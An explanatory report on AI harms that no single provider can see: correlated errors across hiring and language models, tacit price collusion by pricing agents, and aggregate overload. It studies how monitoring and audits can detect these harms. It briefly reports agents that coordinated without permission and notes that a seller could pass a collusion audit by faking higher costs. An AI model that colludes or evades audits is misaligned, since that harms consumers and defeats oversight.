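# AI failures that no single provider can see: correlated behaviour, harm to groups and market-wide effects

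## What a provider's logs record, and which failures fall outside them

Companies now leave many routine decisions to AI systems, such as which job applicants a recruiter sees, what a shop charges and when an investor sells. Many different companies supply these systems, and several systems often affect the same person or market. Sometimes they harm people in combination, even though each system stays within its normal range and every supplier's records look ordinary.

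Suppose someone applies to ten employers that use screening tools from several vendors, and all ten turn the applicant down. Each vendor's records show only a low score or two among thousands, and low scores are common. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models at pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play short computer games, advised against 41.8% of applications on average. No vendor therefore has a reason to look into the case, and an audit of its tool could find it performing exactly as it did last month. The ten rejections are alarming only when seen together, and no vendor has a record of them all.

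Something similar happens to real applicants. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% received a negative recommendation from the models every time. Those decisions are all in one vendor's records, whereas the invented applicant's are split among several companies.

A provider is a company that develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others, such as a vendor of hiring software or Anthropic, which sells access to general-purpose language models. A deployer is an organisation, such as an employer, shop or bank, that uses a provider's system for its own purposes. A log is a provider's or deployer's record of its own system's inputs, outputs and actions. A cross-provider failure is a harm that depends on what systems from two or more providers do together.

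An AI agent is an AI system that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and continues. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a language model that only answers a prompt. A pricing agent, for example, changes a price, sees what customers and rivals do, and changes it again. Many of the systems that matter here are not agents in this sense, such as a screening tool that returns a score and stops.

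### Who sees what

Five parties might notice that something has gone wrong, and each of them has a different piece of the picture.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to its own models and the answers; whole sessions only in products it runs itself | Whether anyone carried out the action; requests to other providers' models |
| Deployer | Its own cases from start to finish, including its final decision | How other deployers treated the same person; what the same model does for other customers |
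| Marketplace or exchange | Every price, order and trade on its own platform | Which AI system stands behind an account and why it acted; trades made elsewhere |
| Regulator | Reports, complaints, press coverage and any records it demands | Harm that nobody has noticed or reported |
| Affected person | Their own results from every system they met | Which systems judged them, on what grounds, and how other people fared |

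For the model provider's row, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a first-hand account based on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. A tool call is a request by the model to run a piece of software, for instance to send an email or place an order. The calls came through the interface that lets other companies build products on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could examine each call together with the instructions and conversation around it, but it could not reliably link separate requests into one session of work, so it could not follow a customer's agent from its first step to its last.

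Anthropic also could not always tell whether an action was real. One cluster in the sample consisted of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, and Anthropic states that it cannot determine whether the trades its model orders go through. Some of the riskier-looking activity was probably testing. A customer might also have a person check the agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot see. The sample contains no traffic from any other provider, which is the most important limit for cross-provider failures.

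Anthropic can see far more in Claude Code, its own coding agent, where it can follow workflows from start to finish. So how much a provider can see depends a lot on whether it also runs the product. But a provider learns nothing about a rival's coding product from a complete view of its own.

A marketplace has the widest view of the five because it sees every seller's prices, whichever company's software set them. Reid and colleagues therefore want marketplaces to watch for prices that move together. But a marketplace can't see the reasoning behind a price, and two sellers might raise prices at the same time because both their costs rose.

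Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a survey of existing rules and practice, find that regulators and public incident databases track problems across the industry mainly through media reports and public disclosures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the databases lean towards sudden, dramatic events covered by English-language media and too rarely include slow, spread-out or systemic harms. For example, several thousand people each getting a few more rejection emails than they should is less likely to make the news than a chatbot giving one person lethal advice.

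Definitions may narrow the regulator's view further. The EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to one of several listed harms. The definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, covers "one or more AI systems". The difference matters in the ten-employer case, where it would be hard to point to the one system that malfunctioned. Sidhu and colleagues list a related question as open, which is how to count an incident when the harm from one model spreads across many people or deployments.

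Only the affected person sees all ten rejections. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers and deployers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and detection then depends entirely on reports from the people affected. People report many ordinary faults too. In a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. But a person who gets ten rejections has little to report, because they don't know which tools the employers used, and the rejections might just mean a weak application. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes a real applicant who only eventually learned that all the firms he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm, which seemingly detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it. If the firms had used different algorithms with the same flaw, finding out would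 have been even harder.

Outside researchers face similar limits, as Bommasani and colleagues explain in reviewing the usual methods. A study of a single employer cannot show whether rejection at one firm predicts rejection at another. A correspondence study, in which researchers send out fictitious applications and count the replies, covers many employers but cannot show what part an algorithm played. An audit of the algorithm alone does not show what happened to real applicants.

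### What is missing from the log

A provider's log usually ends before the final outcome. The pymetrics records end with a score and a recommendation, and the employer then decides whom to interview. Employers also use the recommendation differently, with some wanting two bands, some three and some five. A provider can measure its failure rate, the share of cases its system gets wrong, only if it learns the right answers. A screening vendor will rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

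The log may also lack the facts needed to spot harm to a group, even within a single provider. Employers decide whether pymetrics may collect demographic data, and only 40.2% of the applicants in its records reported their race.

A provider's logs also don't record how other systems treated the same person. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) represents these outcomes as a grid with a row for every person and a column for every system, where a 1 means the system failed the person and a 0 means it didn't. A provider with one system has only that system's column, and the affected person knows only their own row. Systemic failure is a row of all 1s, which means that every system the person meets fails them. In hiring, this would be rejection by every employer they applied to. These rows deserve special attention because the harm does not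 grow evenly with the number of failures. Someone who gets nine rejections and one offer still has a job, but someone who gets ten rejections may be left unemployed.

A provider that serves many deployers has records from several of them. The hiring vendor pymetrics, for example, gives each applicant a unique ID, so it could follow the same person across 156 employers, but not to an employer that used a different vendor.

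Finally, the log records little about what the other systems were doing. A pricing agent's log will contain a rival's price, since the agent read it before setting its own. But it won't show whether a person or an algorithm chose that price, or whether the rival's algorithm was responding to the first agent's last move.

### Three ways a cross-provider failure arises

The simplest way for a failure to fall outside any one provider's logs is for several systems to err on the same cases. Hiring tools from two vendors might both mark down anyone with a two-year gap in their employment history, so a person who took time off for an illness fails both. This can happen even though the tools exchange no data and may share no code. Such errors are called correlated because they fall on the same cases more often than they would if the systems erred independently. One source of them is algorithmic monoculture,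 in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms.

Systems can also react to one another. One shop's pricing agent raises the price of a kettle, a rival's agent follows, and neither would profit from lowering it again. Each agent's log shows a sensible response to the going price.

In other cases, the systems' separate effects add up. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user choose later. Even if assistants from several providers each hold only three tables per user, restaurants can end up turning diners away and then sitting half empty, while each provider's log contains only a few routine bookings per user. This can happen without any assistant making an error or responding to another.

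The distinction is useful in practice because detecting each kind of failure takes different evidence. Shared errors show up when someone matches records of the same people across systems. Reactions are visible in the order and timing of moves, and added-up effects appear only in a total. A real event can combine these kinds of failure. Investment advisers from several providers might all sell because they interpret a piece of news the same way, then keep selling because the price is falling.

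Cross-provider failures differ from failures among one company's own agents. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) recounts incidents that OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute each described in August 2026, in which agents built on a single company's models coordinated with one another without permission. Those incidents were serious, but whoever runs such a group of agents can in principle record what all of them did and compare the records. This is hard in practice, since Anthropic cannot reliably link its own customers' requests to one another, but it is an engineering problem that a company could solve by itself. In a cross-provider failure, even perfect records at one company would leave out what happened at the others, a problem that Reid and colleagues call the population-scale monitoring gap.

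### Where these failures sit in the 2025 taxonomy

The most comprehensive survey of these failures is a report by Hammond and colleagues, which the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, published in February 2025. It sorts failures among AI agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether we want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents that share a goal fail to cooperate. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, which includes overusing a common resource. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between sellers who are supposed to compete.

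The report lists seven risk factors that can cause such failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has) and multi-agent security.

Pricing agents that keep prices high are an example of tacit collusion, in which prices stay above the competitive price without any agreement or message between sellers. (The competitive price is the one that results when each seller does the best it can in a single round, given the others' prices.) Overloaded shared services and hoarded restaurant tables are examples of conflict, even though nobody involved is hostile. Waves of selling that trigger more selling are an example of destabilising dynamics.

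The ten-employer case fits the three failure modes less well, because they describe agents that have goals and interact with one another, and two screening tools never interact. Hammond and colleagues instead cover shared errors among the risk factors, as a network effect they call homogeneity and correlated failures. This seems right, but a reader who looks only at the three failure modes will miss the failure for which the evidence from real decisions is perhaps the most direct.

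Miscoordination matters least for hiring, pricing and investment, where competing companies' systems seldom share a goal, but it shows clearly how two sound systems can fail together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which they describe as requiring cars to pull to the left. When both models drove on the same simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment was small and used two versions of one provider's model, so the 77.5% failure rate is not a forecast. But each specialised model was following the rules it had learned, so testing either one alone against its own country's rules would have given no reason to flag it.

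The report's discussion of networks makes the general point that a system evaluated in isolation may work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm globally. A footnote adds that measuring what emerges between agents may require information about deployed agents that neither outsiders nor other model providers can access.

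## Why separate logs cannot show that systems fail together

A company could respond to these blind spots by recording every case, finding out the right answer to each one and measuring its failure rate exactly. Such logs would help with many faults, but they wouldn't show whether the company's system fails the same people as other companies' systems do.

### The failure matrix

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, by Toups and colleagues, calls its grid of people (rows) and systems (columns) the failure matrix. Each 1 in it marks a failure, so someone must first define failure. Toups and colleagues count wrong answers, which requires knowing the right ones. In hiring, people disagree about who deserved the job, so Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Picking on the Same Person* that it may be better to simply count rejections,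 which doesn't change the arithmetic.

A provider can calculate its system's failure rate by averaging its own column. The product of the entries in a row is 1 only if every system failed that person. The average of these products over all the people is the share who suffer systemic failure, but a provider with one column has only one factor of each product.

Toups and colleagues describe three companies hiring from a pool of ten great candidates. In one version, all three wrongly reject the same two people. In the other, each wrongly rejects a different two.

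| Candidate | Same two: firm A | Same two: firm B | Same two: firm C | Different: firm A | Different: firm B | Different: firm C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

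Each firm has a failure rate of 20% in both versions. If the firms all reject the same two people, no firm accepts those two, but if they each reject different people, all ten candidates are accepted by at least two firms.

Firm A's column is also identical in both versions, person by person. Even a perfect log, with every name, every right answer and the reason for every decision, wouldn't let Firm A tell which version it was in.

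The matrix shows screening decisions, which don't determine how many people get jobs. Hedden and Raghavan point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people go jobless whether or not firms share an algorithm. If the three companies had only eight jobs between them, two of the ten candidates would miss out in either version, though perhaps not the same two. This limit doesn't apply when helping one person takes nothing from others, as when a voice assistant learns to understand a speaker with an unusual accent.

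### What failure rates say about overlap

Suppose k systems have failure rates p₁, p₂, …, pₖ, and everyone encounters all of them. How many people could experience a failure from every system?

The share of people whom every system fails can't be larger than the most accurate system's failure rate, because that system fails all of those people too.

The lower limit comes from counting the people who escape systemic failure because at least one system gets them right. System 1 gets a share 1 − p₁ of people right, system 2 gets 1 − p₂ right, and so on. The share who escape is at most the sum of these shares, which is k − (p₁ + … + pₖ). Every system fails the remaining people, so the share who experience systemic failure is at least (p₁ + … + pₖ) − (k − 1), or zero if that number is negative.

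Both limits can be reached, so the failure rates alone cannot give tighter ones. These limits are called Fréchet bounds, and they apply whenever the separate distributions are known but the joint distribution is not. For example, *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) uses the two-variable version to bound the relationship between the outcomes people would have under two different conditions.

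If three systems each fail 20% of people, the share failed by all three can be at most 20%. The lower limit is zero, because 0.6 − 2 is negative. If the systems failed independently, the share would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Among 100,000 people who encounter all three systems, the number failed by all of them could therefore be 0, 800 or 20,000, and each provider would report the same 20% failure rate in every case.

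The lower limit is rarely useful. For k systems, it is above zero only when their average failure rate exceeds (k − 1)/k, which is two thirds for three systems and 90% for ten.

More detailed statistics can narrow the range. According to the same statistics paper, the limits are tighter when they are calculated separately for each group of people with the same characteristics and then averaged. Suppose all three providers publish that they fail 90% of applicants with a long career gap, and that these applicants are 10% of the total. Within that group, the lower limit is 2.7 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. So at least 7% of all applicants are failed by all three providers, and the range shrinks from 0–20% to 7–20%. But this requires figures from all three providers in matching categories, and it works only if they recorded career gaps.

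Comparing records two companies at a time doesn't show how often all three systems fail the same person either. Suppose each pair shares failures on exactly 4% of people, as independence predicts (0.2 × 0.2). The share failed by all three could still be anything from 0 to 4%. Independence predicts 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so the actual share could be up to five times that.

Better logging at each firm cannot show how many people fail at every firm. Someone has to match the records, which means knowing that applicant 5,127 at one firm is applicant 88 at another. Official statistics usually can't help. In the US, large employers report the demographics of their staff to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission each year, but Bommasani and colleagues note in their pymetrics study that the data are aggregated and anonymised, so nobody can link one person's outcomes across employers.

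An experiment in *Picking on the Same Person* shows this with trained models. Bommasani and colleagues used a dataset of 1,000 German credit contracts to train models for two prediction tasks, sometimes on the same examples and sometimes on separate ones. The error rates were nearly identical in both arrangements, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that the models trained on the same examples failed the same people more often. These were small research models, not products, and in some of the other tests the difference in shared failures disappeared or reversed.

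### How much overlap is more than chance

Once someone has matched the rows, they need a baseline for the overlap in failures, because three systems that fail often will fail many of the same people by chance. The usual baseline assumes that each system keeps its own failure rate but fails people independently of the other systems.

The number of failures per person then follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, like the number of heads from tossing several differently weighted coins. For three systems that each fail 20% of people, it predicts that 51.2% of people meet no failures, 38.4% meet one, 9.6% meet two and 0.8% meet three. Bommasani and colleagues explain the idea using job applicants. The observed figure is how often one applicant gets rejected by all three firms, X, Y and Z. The baseline is how often three randomly chosen applicants would all get rejected if one applied to X, another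 to Y and the third to Z.

*Picking on the Same Person* turns the comparison into a single number, which can be called the homogenisation ratio:

homogenisation ratio = observed share failed by every system ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)

A ratio of 0 means that nobody fails everywhere. A ratio of 1 means that as many people fail everywhere as would if the failures were independent, and a higher ratio means that more do. In the ten-candidate example, the ratio is 25 (20% ÷ 0.8%) when the firms reject the same two people and 0 when they reject different people.

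The ratio needs careful reading because its maximum depends on the failure rates. For three systems that each fail 50% of people, it can't exceed 4, while for three systems that each fail 5%, it can reach 400. If the 5% systems all fail the same 1% of people, the ratio is 80. If the 50% systems all fail the same 25%, the ratio is only 2, even though 25 times as many people are failed by all three systems. Toups and colleagues found a real case of this in software that reads emotions from faces. On pictures that human labellers disagreed about, the shared failures looked worse when measured as observed minus expected, but less bad when measured as a ratio. It seems wise to report both measures, along with the share of people whom every system fails.

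One objection is that independence is too low a baseline, because some cases are harder than others. Every system might fail on a blurred photo even if the systems have nothing in common. Toups and colleagues work out the effect. Suppose 20% of cases are hard, and each of three systems fails on 60% of the hard cases and 10% of the rest. Each system then fails on 20% of cases overall. If their errors are independent within each kind of case, all three fail together on 4.4% of cases, which is 5.5 times the 0.8% expected if their errors were independent across all cases.

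So a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the systems share a flaw. Toups and colleagues keep the simple baseline anyway, partly because people and models can find different cases hard. A picture that is easy for a person can be hard for every model, perhaps because the models all learned from similar data. Correcting for difficulty could then hide the shared failures that the measure is meant to find. Toups and colleagues also argue that the cause of the failures makes no difference to the harm. This seems right, since a person whom every system fails is no better off if their case was difficult.

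Bommasani and colleagues offer a group version of their measure for cases where nobody can match individuals across systems. It needs only each system's failure rate for each group, but it can miss much of the correlation. When they trained models on US census data, the models failed the same individuals more often than independence predicts, yet the measure for racial groups stayed close to 1, the value expected under independence. Publishing failure rates by race would therefore have revealed little of the overlap.

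### When systems react to one another

The failure matrix treats every decision as fixed, which is reasonable for two screening tools that never interact. In a market, however, a rival's next price may depend on the last price it saw. Judging whether a pricing agent helps to keep prices high therefore requires knowing what would have happened if it had charged less, including how the rival would have responded. Logs cannot show this because they record only what actually happened.

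Suppose two shops each buy kettles for $20 apiece and sell them for $40. Each shop sells 50 a day and makes a profit of $1,000. If the first shop had charged $35 and its rival had stayed at $40, the first shop might have sold 90 kettles and made $1,350. If the rival had matched the cut, each shop might have sold 55 and made $825. Whether $40 was a mistake depends on how the rival would have responded, and the first shop's log doesn't show that.

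Even the sales figures for $35 would be guesses. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) assumes that a seller observes demand only at the price it posted.

Researchers in online learning, the study of algorithms that choose repeatedly and learn from the results, met the same difficulty. They usually score an algorithm by its regret, which is how much better it would have done by repeating the single action that turned out best. To calculate this, they keep the opponent's recorded moves and replace the algorithm's actions with that one. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) objected that this makes little sense if the opponent reacts to the algorithm, because the recorded moves would be responses to actions that the algorithm never took in the imagined history.

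In their proof, Arora and colleagues describe an opponent who looks only at the algorithm's first move. If that move is the wrong one, the algorithm loses every later round whatever it does; otherwise, it never loses. Even after a wrong first move, the algorithm's regret is zero, because no other action would have helped in any of the recorded rounds. Arora and colleagues therefore proposed policy regret, which compares the result with what would have happened if the algorithm had played differently from the start and the opponent had reacted to that.

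A company can recover some of this missing information by experiment, such as cutting its price and keeping it there until the rival's response settles. According to *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), if the opponent follows a fixed rule that depends only on a certain number of past rounds, repeating one policy for that many rounds reveals the opponent's settled response.

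The method of Arora and colleagues relies on the same idea and is slow. For a standard learning problem, its guaranteed limit on the total shortfall grows with the number of rounds to the power of two thirds, whereas the limit under the ordinary measure of regret grows with the square root. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee good results if the opponent's memory is unlimited, because the opponent might punish an early move forever. A real rival may also change its rule halfway through the experiment.

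One seller's log can still help detect tacit collusion. A colluding seller usually passes up profit it could have made by undercutting its rivals' current prices, like the extra $350 a day in the kettle example. Hartline and colleagues designed a statistical audit that looks for such missed gains in a single seller's data, without any rival's records. Holding the rivals' prices fixed is useful for this purpose. The seller's algorithm must sometimes try other prices, so that the log contains some evidence about them.

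The audit's designers acknowledge that it has gaps. A seller can pass by acting as though its costs were higher than they are. If the kettle had cost the shop $30, a price of $40 would have made a profit of $500 a day and a price of $35 only $450, so staying at $40 would look competitive.

The choice of test also matters. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, prove that if an algorithm only has to do as well as the best single price in hindsight, an opponent can manipulate it into charging more than the competitive price. They prefer a stricter test that checks whether, for each price the seller used, another price would have earned more on the same occasions. Both papers are theoretical. Even if a seller passed, a regulator would learn only about that seller's conduct, not why prices in the market are high.

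### When small effects add up

In other cases, each provider's share of the harm is too small to notice, and no system makes a mistake or reacts to anything.

Suppose the AI assistants of 20 providers all book appointments through the same public website, which can handle 110,000 requests an hour. Each provider's assistants send an average of 5,000 requests an hour, with a standard deviation of about 500. One morning, every provider's assistants send 5,600 in the same hour. The total is 112,000, and the website goes down.

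For a single provider, 600 extra requests is 1.2 standard deviations above the average. If the variation follows a bell curve, a rise at least this large happens by chance in about one hour in nine, so an alarm set at this level would give nearly three false alarms a day. Sidhu and colleagues note that people have to check such alerts by hand and that the burden grows with the number of alerts. A sensible provider would therefore set its alarm much higher and miss the event.

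The excess is much easier to detect in the total, because the providers' random variations partly cancel out. If those variations are independent, the total has a standard deviation of only about 2,240 requests an hour. An excess of 12,000 is more than five standard deviations, which chance would produce less than once in ten million hours. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because all providers share some of the variation, such as the Monday morning rush.

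If the increase lasts, a provider can detect it alone, because 600 extra requests an hour, averaged over a day, would stand out clearly from the noise. But the provider would learn only that its traffic had grown by 12%, which most companies would take as good news. Whether the growth does any harm depends on the total across all 20 providers. A cryptographic method called secure aggregation can compute that total without revealing what each provider contributed.

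### What a provider can find out alone

A provider can test its rivals' publicly available systems by sending them the same cases it sends its own model, which fills in complete rows of the matrix. Bommasani and colleagues point out that measuring homogenisation takes only black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. If three systems each fail on 20% of 1,000 test cases and their failures are independent, all three should fail together on about eight cases, so 40 would be hard to attribute to chance. Toups and colleagues analysed data of this kind on commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and found more shared failures than would be expected if the systems failed independently.

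Such a test costs little, so a provider that wants to know whether a rival's system makes the same errors has little reason not to run one. But the test cases may differ from real customers. The test also works only where outsiders can use the rival's system, and Bommasani and colleagues complain that hiring tools are mostly closed to them. A shop can test a rival's pricing agent only by changing its own prices, which brings back the problem of reactions.

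A provider that serves most of a market is better placed because it holds many columns of the matrix. It can also fill in blank cells. The models at pymetrics always give the same answer to the same input, so Bommasani and colleagues could use them to score a sample of applicants for jobs those applicants had never applied for. Hedden and Raghavan make a related point in defence of monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Discrimination may be easier to find and fix if a single algorithm ranks everyone, because the outcomes follow directly from that ranking. With many algorithms, outcomes also depend on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first.

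But a vendor would need a very large market share to see all of a person's applications. Suppose someone applies to ten employers chosen at random. A vendor that serves 60% of employers would see all ten applications only 0.6% of the time, and even one that serves 90% would see all ten only about 35% of the time. If a vendor saw nine of the applications and its models rejected all nine, its records couldn't show whether the tenth employer made an offer.

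## How systems from different providers come to make the same mistakes

Two companies' systems can fail the same people for several reasons. The companies may have trained their models on the same web pages and then refined them in similar ways. One may have trained its model on the other's answers, or both may have built on the same free model. Even two very different systems will make the same mistake if they look up the answer on the same outdated website.

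Researchers know much more about how often systems share errors than about why they do.

### Nine commercial services, 2020 to 2022

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* reports an early measurement of shared mistakes in commercial products. Toups and colleagues used an audit in which other researchers had sent the same eleven datasets to commercial services every year from 2020 to 2022. The audit covered nine services, three for each of three tasks: reading emotions from faces, recognising spoken commands and judging whether a review is positive. The inputs were test data, not customers' requests.

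DIGIT is a dataset of about 2,000 recordings of people saying digits. Microsoft's speech recognition service got 21.7% of them wrong, IBM's 25.9% and Google's 47.2%. If the services had erred independently, all three would have failed on 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472, or about 2.7%, of the recordings. They failed together on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. When Microsoft's service got a recording wrong, the other two both got it wrong 59% of the time, compared with the 12% expected if their errors were independent.

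The other ten datasets showed the same pattern. On a set of Chinese-language reviews, the three services had failure rates of 11.0%, 15.1% and 18.1%. If their failures were independent, all three would fail on 0.3% of the reviews, but they all failed on 6.5%.

Improvements to individual services did little to reduce the failures that all of them shared. Toups and colleagues looked at each time a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. On average, only 10% of the newly correct answers were on cases that both other services got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors the service could have fixed. Amazon's service cut its failure rate on the Chinese reviews by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. It corrected its answers on 78 reviews that all three services had got wrong, but it also began to fail on 78 others that both other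 services already got wrong, so the number of reviews that all three failed stayed the same.

### Language models that pick the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Stanford's HELM leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. The models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks among the three wrong options. The Hugging Face leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

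This measure is narrower than systemic failure because it captures how similar the errors are when both models fail, not how often both fail. If two screening tools can only output yes or no and both are wrong about the same person, they have always made the same error.

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for these factors. On HELM, the regression estimates about 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only 2.2 points there. So an employer who avoids a competitor's vendor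 but picks another top model may gain little variety.

Some of the agreement among good models may come from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, the test behind the Hugging Face data, and found that every pair shared more wrong answers than chance would produce. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, but in six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. If 2% of a test's questions have a wrong key, they could account for a fifth of the errors of a model that gets 10% wrong, but only a small part of the errors of one that gets half wrong. Bradley regards such questions as exceptional, though, and they can hardly explain agreement this widespread.

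Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. These errors were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for average models from different companies. This figure is less reliable than the others, because an odd human rating shifts every model's measured error by the same amount.

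They then used the models' ratings to simulate a job market in which every firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model for the same job, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interviews. Drawing all the models from one company, or using only each company's latest, excluded somewhat more people than a random mix, but this effect was small compared with that of sharing a single model. Some of the excluded applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

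The results changed when each firm had one job to fill and applicants could choose between offers. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms shared a model, because the few favoured applicants had many offers. But applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to get a job when firms shared a model, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. The résumés were real, but no actual employer took part.

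### Models on the market in 2026

Newer models still get the same problems wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), though with so few such problems the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 2.3%. This underestimate grew as Chen added more language models, which suggests that some problems are hard for all of them, a pattern that comparing two at a time misses.

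Multiple-choice tests may understate how often AI systems fail together in ordinary use, where nobody supplies a list of options. With dozens of models and four options, at least one model will usually guess the right answer. Chen gave models graduate-level science questions as multiple choice and found none that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and had the models write their own answers, there were 10 that every model got wrong.

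Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a group of models provides. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority view as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation between two models' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

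effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 models and φ = 0.391, the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A bank that has several companies' models check a decision may therefore be getting only about two independent opinions, however many models it uses. Having the models reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

Models from different providers also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from an earlier study.

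### Questions with no right answer

People also use language models for open-ended requests, where answers can be alike without being wrong. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 50 answers from each model to each of 100 such prompts. It scored their similarity with an embedding, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The answers were very similar, even between models from different families.

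However, any two answers to the same prompt will look fairly similar on this measure. A metaphor that describes time as a river and one that describes it as a thief still share a topic, a length and a tone. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that pairs of answers with different ideas score 0.70 to 0.72, where 1 means identical. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that two answers share the same idea.

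*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares models only on the same prompt. Across 18 models and 300 questions, the average distance between two answers was 0.101 if they came from the same model and 0.176 if they came from different models. For randomly paired answers, it was 0.895. Switching models thus changed the answer only a little more than asking the same model again.

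*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages and found that, in every language, answers from a single model were more alike than human answers. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) asked models to choose which sentences in a text matter, and they agreed with each other several times more than with human readers. If thousands of investors asked different companies' assistants which line of an earnings report to worry about, many of them might be pointed to the same one.

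### Where the shared errors come from

The best evidence on overlapping training data still comes from Bommasani and colleagues' experiments with small models. Training on the same examples increased shared failures in some tests but not in others. Nobody outside the companies can run this comparison on commercial systems. Toups and colleagues could not determine whether shared data or components explained their results, because too little was public about how the nine services worked.

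Similar post-training is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is less direct. Post-training is the further training a company gives a model that has already learned from a mass of text, often using people's ratings of its answers. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models produce less varied reviews and code than the data they learned from, and Kim and colleagues cite work showing that the narrowing is worse after training on human ratings. But that work compares a model with its source data, not with rival models. Post-training would lead rival models to make the same mistakes only if it narrowed them towards the same answers, which could well happen if companies hire similar raters and give them similar instructions.

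A model trained on another model's outputs could pick up its mistakes along with its skills. The evidence for this is little more than one suspicious case. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. One might have been trained on the other's outputs, or both might derive from the same earlier model, and test results can't distinguish between these explanations.

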